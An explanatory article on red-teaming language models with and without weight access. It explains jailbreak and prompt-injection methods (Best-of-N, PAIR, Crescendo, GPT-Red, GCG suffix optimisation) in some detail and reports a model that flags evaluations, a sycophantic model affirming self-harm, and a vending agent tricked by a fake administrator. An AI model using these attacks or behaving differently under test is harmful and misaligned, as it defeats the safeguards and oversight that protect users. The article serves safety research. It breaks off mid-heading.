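# Red-teaming AI models with and without access to their weights

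## Red-teaming and the kinds of access a tester can have

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find its failures before others do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the military to cybersecurity and then to AI. The usual targets today are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and change the model. Many developers keep the weights private and let the public reach the model only through an endpoint, a web page or programming interface that takes in a message and returns a reply. Testers with the weights have very different tools from testers at the endpoint, so the two groups can find different failures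 in the same model.

Developers run in-house red teams and bring in outside specialists before they release a model. They then publish a summary of the findings in a "system card", a document that accompanies the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes this routine and criticises it because exercises tend to stop once harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could have done anything with that text, and because system cards usually give too little detail for anyone to repeat the work.

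### What a red team looks for

The best-known target is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. "Safeguards" covers everything meant to stop harmful output, from training the model to refuse to banning accounts. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, which makes it a much more serious problem for the developer. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of test cases) in which an attack works. The result depends a good deal on how many tries the attacker gets. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. With only one attempt, they would succeed less often.

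In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in an indirect prompt injection the user is often the victim. A third party hides instructions in content read by an AI agent, which is a model set up to act through software tools over many steps. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that this works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel, so it can treat a line in a web page or an email as an instruction. For example, an assistant that reads someone's mail might come upon a message telling it to forward private emails to a stranger.

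Red teams also look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at laboratory work with viruses. These tests measure what the model can do, even if it would normally refuse, so testers use a helpful-only model when they can get one. This is a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Hidden behaviour is harder to test for because the tester may not know what triggers it. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, such as a phrase no ordinary tester would think to type that switches off the safeguards. A model may also behave differently when its situation looks like a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that the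 model's output mentioned being evaluated so often that the group would not treat its own tests as reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

### The model and the system around it

A hosted chatbot has other parts besides the model's weights. The operator usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. Separate models called safety classifiers may block harmful inputs or outputs. The chatbot may also have tools for searching the web or running code. The operator can log what users do, limit how many queries they send and ban them.

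When a tester asks a model guarded by classifiers for something forbidden and gets nothing useful back, the tester may not be able to tell why from the endpoint. A classifier may have blocked the request before it reached the model, the model may have refused, or the model may have answered in full and a classifier blocked the answer. In the last case, a single classifier error would release a dangerous answer. For this reason, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the guardrails on a released product can obscure how capable the underlying model is.

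The system around a model can also make it less safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same language model does as a plain chatbot, so a clean result on the bare model does not show that an agent built on it is safe. Majumdar and colleagues think that current practice focuses far too much on the bare model and neglects interactions between models, users and their environment. Red-teamers need to at least state whether they attacked the model alone or the whole system.

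### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the standard vocabulary for a tester's access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added outside-the-box.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. In a typical session, the tester makes a forbidden request, gets a refusal, rewords the request as part of a story, and tries again. Programs can also do the rewording, thousands of times over. Casper and colleagues point out that the tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system.

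Grey-box access adds some internal signals or controls. A common one is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token. If ten rewordings of a prompt all end in the same refusal, a black-box tester sees ten identical failures, but a tester who sees log-probabilities can tell which rewording made the refusal least likely and continue from that one.

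White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input) and gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, so a tester can use it to improve an attack, while a black-box tester has to guess. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve an attack, in which an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, which is better evidence against this kind of pandering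 than a set of conversations that show none.

Outside-the-box access gives a tester information about how a model was trained, tested and deployed, including data, code, documentation and internal test results. For example, a tester might learn that the training feedback came from an unrepresentative group of people, and then look for the biases that group would be likely to pass on. This access is independent of the other kinds, so a tester can have the training records without the weights, or vice versa.

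The boundaries between these categories are unclear, especially for grey-box access. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. They class it as a very light grey, although their own table shows that it permits every white-box technique except copying. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do, which helps with cases such as a customer who fine-tunes a model through a public interface and so changes its behaviour without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues, who have since defined formal access levels for outside evaluators based on the black-, grey- and white-box categories, treat information about the model and time to test it as separate matters.

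The version of the system a tester can query also matters. Charnock and colleagues classify querying a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off as black-box access. A tester with this access sees no more of the model's internals than a paying customer does, but is in a far better position to learn what the model can do.

### Open weights are not the same as white-box access

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Downloading the weights gives a tester unlimited white-box access, with no query limits or account bans. The downloaded copy also stays the same over time, while a hosted model may change.

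But the training data and code may stay private. A tester who finds something strange in a downloaded model can establish exactly what it does and still be unable to trace it to the data. The download also leaves out any service a company has built around the model. If the company runs the same weights behind a system prompt and two classifiers, an attack that works on the tester's copy may fail on the company's website. The finding still matters, because anyone else can download the weights and run them without those protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats outside filters on open-weight models as trivial to disable.

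A closed model can be white-box for selected testers, because "open" and "closed" describe who may have the weights, while "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much of the model's internals a particular tester can see. Casper and colleagues discuss interfaces that run a tester's procedures remotely, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and contracts like those that bind financial auditors.

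The distinction matters more because the open models are not the strongest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, so the models whose weights anyone can examine are generally not the ones with the newest and least understood capabilities.

### What a clean search is worth

When a red team finds a failure, the failure exists. There is room for error in judging whether an output is really harmful, but no further searching can make a genuine finding go away. When a red team finds nothing, much less follows. Write h(x) for how harmful the system's response to input x is. The testers try some set of inputs T, out of all possible inputs X. The worst response in T can be as bad as the worst in X or milder, but never worse:

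max of h over T ≤ max of h over X

The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, and the result doesn't show how much worse the model could behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It cites OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-4o, which reportedly failed in April 2025 to detect flattery strong enough to make the model affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

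Statistics can do a little better than this, on one condition. Suppose that every query has the same chance p of producing a failure and that the queries are independent. The chance that n queries all come back clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero. They gave it for n above 30 and credited it to Hanley.

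Ten thousand clean queries therefore put the upper bound at 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In a service with ten million uses a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean queries, which is three days of the service's traffic. Real test sets are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

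The condition is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use. Ordinary drift in what people ask can break it, and an attacker breaks it deliberately. In an invented example, one input in a million always produces a dangerous answer and the rest never do. Ten thousand random queries will miss it about 99% of the time, and the resulting bound of 0.03% will be correct, since the average failure rate is only 0.0001%. But the bound offers no protection against an attacker who searches for the dangerous input. Once found, that input works every time and can be passed on to other people.

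Attackers can also send the same query many times. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that seem to fail have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, often below 1%. At 1%, an attacker who sends the query 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

Their own remedy is to forecast the tail by measuring the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest queries in a small sample, observing how these rise as the sample grows, and extending the trend. In tests on older Claude models with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried for this measure, the method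 underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler curve. This is real progress on the problem of scale, but it does not address attackers, because the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that adversaries do not adapt. Most of the experiments also relied on access to log-probabilities, and a tester who sees only text would have to send each query many times to estimate the same probabilities.

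Testers can also miss harms however many queries they make. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, observes that a benchmark fixes its list of harms in advance, and that attackers who work within that list, whether human or automated, won't find a harm missing from it. In an open-weight model, he found harms that English benchmarks missed but that appeared with prompts in other languages. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may miss what people with more time, resources or luck would find, and that the results can change as new attacks appear.

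Deeper access helps with some of this. Testers can search harder with gradients, remove the refusals, or alter the weights slightly and see what comes out, and each of these can raise the lower bound. It is more doubtful that access can ever turn a search that finds no failures into proof of safety. Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, whereas a thorough understanding of a model's internal computations could count as evidence that a failure is absent, though they call scaling up that kind of analysis an open challenge. Two years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still held that no established method could provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks, with or without the weights.

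## Testing with queries alone

A tester who can only query a model sends an input, scores the reply, uses the score to revise the input, and repeats. According to *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), after each scored reply an automated attacker can go on to the next message, reword the current one, return to an earlier point in the conversation, or stop.

Progress depends on how much the tester can learn from each reply. A reply may show only whether the attempt succeeded, or it may include text that helps the tester revise the next attempt. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities. Strictly speaking, that makes the access grey-box, but the tester still sends a query and uses the reply to choose the next one.

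It is hard to score whether an attack has succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a crude test that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. The researchers then examined 50 replies from one of the three models and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

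### Trying again

If the tester learns only whether each attempt succeeded, each query yields one bit of information. A failure doesn't show what to change, so the obvious next step is to try again.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only queries. The researchers made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sent it, checked the reply, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half the requests. When the researchers sent a successful input again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so the successes often came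 from chance rather than from wording that worked reliably.

Those models are old, but small chances of success still add up over many tries, even without random changes to the wording. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 once each, in plain form, and none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, their model-based scorer classified at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

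Extra attempts can help an attacker less than a constant chance of success would suggest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strong prompt injections got past that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because the injections succeeded quickly in some cases and hardly ever in others.

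Extrapolating the success rate to more tries is risky. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of the number of tries. They used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at large numbers of tries to the limited size of the datasets. A forecast for ten times as many tries as were tested may be accurate enough to use, but a forecast for a thousand times as many would be a guess.

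### Reading the reply

A model that refuses a request often gives a reason, which the tester can address in the next prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that automates this process. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier exchanges, which remain in the attacker's context.

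With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against the open-weight model Vicuna, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. A typical success took a few dozen queries, compared with about 256,000 for the gradient-based method the researchers also tested. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose a judge that gave few false positives, and it missed 47% of real jailbreaks in their own check.

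Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* that changing the judge inside PAIR's loop hardly affected whether any of 25 attempts succeeded. Better judges only helped to pick out the best attempt.

PAIR puts the whole attack in one message, whereas people often spread an attack over a conversation. They begin with harmless questions, get the model to accept a framing, and move towards the forbidden request in steps, so that no single message looks alarming. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which human testers succeeded this way on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that had kept the success rates of automated single-message attacks below 10%. Such testing takes experts a lot of time.

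Automated attackers can also hold conversations. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used queries alone to test eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also ran 499 conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which an attacker model pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies and adapted to the replies.

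| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues summarise this as a two- to tenfold increase, though their figures range from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the single prompts came at random from a company database, while the conversations pursued a fixed list of goals and gave the attacker several chances to recover from a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, wrote the attacks and scored them.

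Zhang and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. They tested five conversational attacks under their original conditions, which allowed up to 50 exchanges, and again with at most ten. On GPT-4o, one attack's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while that of Crescendo, a gradual-escalation method, rose slightly. Changing the judge made an even bigger difference. One attack scored 86.8% with its own judge but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. With both the ten-exchange limit and the three-judge rule, Crescendo still scored 67.3% on GPT-4o, but only 18.3% on the newer GPT-5.

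Attacking through conversation works, but it is less clear how much it adds over single messages at equal effort. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave each approach one attempt at the same kinds of harmful request and found that conversations exposed more failures, though a six-turn conversation uses six messages. Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo and PAIR the same number of queries. PAIR did better overall, but Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. Conversation may be worth the effort mainly against models that a single message can't break.

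The attacker also may not need to read the replies. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker to plan the whole conversation in advance, and reports a higher first-attempt success rate than the methods it was compared with. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, the two attacks that adjusted each message to the conversation so far did best.

### Log-probabilities and trained attackers

Log-probabilities can save a tester many queries. Suppose that one wording of a request gives a compliant opening a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in ten thousand. A tester who sees only the text would need thousands of replies to notice the difference. With log-probabilities, which here are about −13.8 and −9.2, one query per wording is enough. A program can then make a small random change to the wording, keep it if the log-probability rises, and repeat. A higher log-probability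 doesn't guarantee compliance, however, because a model can open as if to comply and then refuse.

An attacker can also learn from many attacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI found that earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known tactics or to produce new ones that didn't work. It later used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its own browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, which used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

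GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. In each round of training, it receives a malicious goal and one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a search result. It drafts an attack, tries it on a defender model, revises it and submits a final version. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that the attack broke the rules, for example by altering something an outsider couldn't control (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both models keep learning. In early runs with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

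OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model from which they had built GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 had to write an attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans. When it could query the target and revise its attack, it did far better, though GPT-Red did better still. Much of GPT-Red's advantage over the humans therefore came from being able to query and revise. In a separate experiment, an attacker that made its queries in sequence and learned from each one beat an attacker that made the same number of independent attempts.

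GPT-Red often has access to the defender's full record of actions and its log-probabilities, which an outsider usually wouldn't, so the 84% is not a purely black-box result. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss, and that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images.

GPT-Red was closer to an outsider's position when it attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then persuaded the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red succeeded by disguising its attack as a message from a trusted administrator.

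OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement over earlier models, but because GPT-5.6 was trained against this attacker, the figure doesn't measure how well it would resist a different one.

### Testing a model more capable than the tester

Panfilov and colleagues studied what happens when the target is more capable than its attacker. They first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of ability. They then tested more than 500 pairings of attacker and target, using PAIR and Crescendo. They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam.

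More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. To measure the gap, the researchers converted the attacker's score a and the target's score t, both as fractions, to a scale without upper or lower limits:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Their median fit across targets was

logit(attack success rate) ≈ 1.5δ − 0.7

When attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is about 33% of requests, counting the best of up to 25 attempts. The researchers assumed that a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. For this tester against a target that scores 96%, δ is about −1 and the predicted success rate falls to 10%.

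Taken literally, this means that people will find fewer failures as models improve, even if the failures are still there. A weaker tester finding no failures would then be poor evidence of safety. But an exam score is a crude measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more closely with the social-science parts of the exam than with the science and engineering parts, which suggests that persuasion matters. People also reuse tricks from one target on the next, which neither PAIR nor Crescendo does. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specially trained attackers might not fit the curve, and GPT-Red seems to be one, since it outperformed the model OpenAI built it from.

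Practising testers have also reported evidence against the forecast. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that his team had broken every model it had tried. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. He credits targeted work on safeguards for the improvement. In data from a competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues also found a few outliers in their data, early Llama models with heavy safety training that resisted much stronger attackers.

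Human testers are still useful, but they would be unwise to work without AI attackers. Developers also need to repeat their tests when a stronger open-weight model appears, because outsiders can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests and use it to attack systems already in service.

### What queries find and what they miss

Query testing is good at finding failures that ordinary users and attackers can reach, because the tester has the same access they do. It also tests the whole system. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Testers who looked only at the model's weights would have had trouble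 predicting that difference.

The loop may not find a rare trigger, because it needs near misses to get different replies from complete misses, and with a backdoor they may not. For example, if a model misbehaves only after three particular words in a particular order, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion possible phrases. A phrase with two of the three words right may get the same normal reply as any other, and trying every phrase at a million queries a day would take more than 300,000 years.

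Panfilov and colleagues note that human red-teamers also often miss strange but effective strings that automated searches with access to the weights can find. Some automated attackers miss them by design. In its training on jailbreaks, GPT-Red gets no credit for an attack that doesn't resemble a plausible user conversation. Finding unnatural inputs doesn't always require the weights, since Hughes and colleagues found effective random misspellings using only queries. But without internal signals, a tester has little to guide the search.

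Querying a model is least useful for finding out why it fails. Chang and colleagues suggest, based on the companies' technical reports, that some models did badly because their developers put capability ahead of safety. They may be right, but eight success rates can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. The problem is worse with closed systems. Zhang and colleagues concede that their results may reflect the company's safeguards as well as the model.

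### Whether attackers' limits make query testing enough

A developer could argue, with some justification, that attacks requiring the weights don't matter for a closed model, because outsiders can't carry them out. OpenAI restricted what GPT-Red could alter because a list of impossible attacks would be of little use. Real attackers can even be more constrained than testers, since a user who sends thousands of variants of a request for a chemical weapon risks a ban long before one of them works.

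The argument fails for open-weight models because attackers have the weights. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can change.

For closed models, the argument is flawed because equal access doesn't mean equal effort. A red team has limited time and staff. Attackers as a group have far more of both, and one of them can share a successful jailbreak with the rest, so a red team with the same access will probably find less than they do. Access to log-probabilities or weights can make up some of the difference. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it gives GPT-Red log-probabilities that most outsiders would not see.

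Attackers' tools also improve after the test is over, and some attackers develop their methods on an open model before trying them on a closed one. Some failures don't need an attacker. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may cause harm in ordinary use, whether or not outsiders have its weights. The argument is strongest when the question is only whether people can break a hosted service today with about as much effort as the testers spent.

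## Testing with gradients, and whether it finds more

In published comparisons, white-box testers have sometimes been better at finding failures than testers who can only send queries, but they have often done worse and used more computing power. They should have done much better, since they can use gradients to guide the search.

### How a gradient guides the search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The tester adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that the search will alter, to an unchanged harmful request. The tester also picks a target opening sentence, in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The researchers targeted the opening because a request has many possible harmful answers and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.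 Targeting only the first word would be too loose, since a suffix could then succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

For a suffix s, the search tries to minimise the loss

L(s) = −log p(target | request, s)

The loss is the target's negative log-probability, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to begin its response with the target.

With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 600,000 ways to swap a single token, which is too many to try at every step. The gradient supplies a shortlist. Write the token at one position as a list of 30,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token now in place and a 0 for every other. The gradient g of the loss has one entry for each number in that list, and the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

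L(after) − L(before) ≈ g_b − g_a

One backward pass through the model gives an estimate of how every possible token swap in the suffix would change the loss. The tester keeps the most promising tokens at each position, draws a random sample of swaps from them, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, and adopts the best. The next step starts from the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues normally ran 500 steps with 512 trial swaps in each. That makes 256,000 trials, compared with a few dozen queries for PAIR.

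Testing with gradients succeeded more often against Llama 2. Chao and colleagues had succeeded on only 4% of requests, while Zou and colleagues succeeded on 56% against the 7-billion-parameter version when they optimised a separate suffix for each request. They also optimised one suffix on 25 requests together, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests, which makes it a universal jailbreak. The two teams used different requests and scoring, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

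Scoring needs particular care with GCG, because the attack optimises the opening of the reply and crude scoring methods check little else. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scoring replies by their opening consistently overstated GCG's success compared with using a language model to judge their meaning.

### Why gradients help less with text than with images

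Researchers developed gradient attacks on image classifiers. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and a gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes well. An attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient, and repeat until thousands of invisible changes together produce a wrong answer.

A prompt can't be changed in tiny steps, because each swap replaces a whole word. The gradient describes only the slope at the starting point, so the swap with the best estimate may raise the loss. GCG therefore needs trial runs to check the swaps, and these account for nearly all of its computation.

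The success of a gradient-based attack depends heavily on how its search uses the gradient. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older gradient method that picks one token position at each step and then looks for a replacement only there. With the same number of trials, GCG made the model Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Two other gradient methods, which optimise a continuous stand-in for the text and then convert it back into tokens, never succeeded in this test.

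Another problem is that the search aims for one fixed opening to the model's reply. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) points out that this ignores prompts that would make the model comply in other words. A person trying to talk a model into helping can accept compliance in any wording.

Gradients are still much better than blind search when the output has to be exact. *Claudini* (2026) compares how well 33 attack methods, given the same amount of compute, can force five small open-weight models to produce a random sequence of ten tokens. GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, while four methods that don't use gradients ended between 10.5 and 15.7. The worst of the four was an adaptation of the random-misspelling attack by Hughes and colleagues. But a few gradient methods did no better than these four, and one finished at 17.8. The task also suits gradients unusually well, because nobody can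 persuade a model to say a meaningless random sequence. The researchers caution that a method that scores poorly here may still be a good jailbreak.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A gradient search can also fail on a model that is easy to fool, because the gradient is useless. Suppose an image classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the pixel. A slightly larger change crosses a rounding threshold and may fool the classifier as easily as it would without the rounding.

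Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found it in defences that use operations such as rounding, in defences that add randomness, which makes any single gradient a poor guide, and in defences with very long chains of computation, where the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. They worked around all three. For rounding, they ran the classifier normally but left out the rounding step when calculating the gradient. For randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

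They then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers had claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The accuracy of several defended classifiers fell to zero, in some cases when no pixel value had changed by more than about 3% of its range.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, and the most useful for red-teamers is a query-only attack that does better than a gradient attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a query-only attack does better, the gradient attack has probably got stuck. The absence of warning signs proves little, however. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel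 and colleagues (2022) objected that other researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although the signs miss some cases.

### Ten models and the cost of attacking them

Red teams have limited budgets, so they also need to know how a gradient search compares with other uses of the same computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on ten open-weight models, using GCG, PAIR and a template attack that wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, such as role play. Each attack had at most ten steps per request. The researchers tested 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar set, JailbreakBench, and repeated everything ten times.

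They counted cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, and usually in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. In each GCG step, they tried 128 swaps and counted the gradient as three more runs. For a model with 8 billion weights and an input of 100 tokens, that comes to

131 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100 ≈ 210 TFLOPs

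before the model has written a reply or a judge has scored it. In a template step, the tester only needs a reply and a score. A reply of 250 tokens takes about 4 TFLOPs, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens takes about 32, for a total of 36. With the reply and the judge included, a GCG step costs nearly seven times as much as a template step. Most of the template step's cost is the judge, so if judging were free, the ratio would be over fifty.

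The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps. The four Tulu3 models are successive training stages of one model. The base model was trained only to predict text. SFT adds training on example answers, DPO adds training on preferences between answers, and RLVR adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
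|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu3-8B-DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu3-8B-RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, served only as a target for suffixes that the researchers had developed on another model.

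GCG came last or tied in every row. On Tulu3-8B-DPO it also needed about 521 TFLOPs per request to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 80 for PAIR and 41 for templates. A GCG run over the 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, while a run of PAIR or templates took an hour or less.

Under all three attacks, Tulu3 was safest after SFT, and the later training made it easier to break. The effect of model size depended on the attack. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose twentyfold for GCG but less than threefold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and the fall in its success rate from 99% to 73% supports this. But much of the twentyfold rise occurs because the larger model has about 14 times as many weights, so each GCG step takes about 14 times as much compute.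 Most of the compute in a template step goes to the judge, which stays the same size.

### A model that looked safer only from outside

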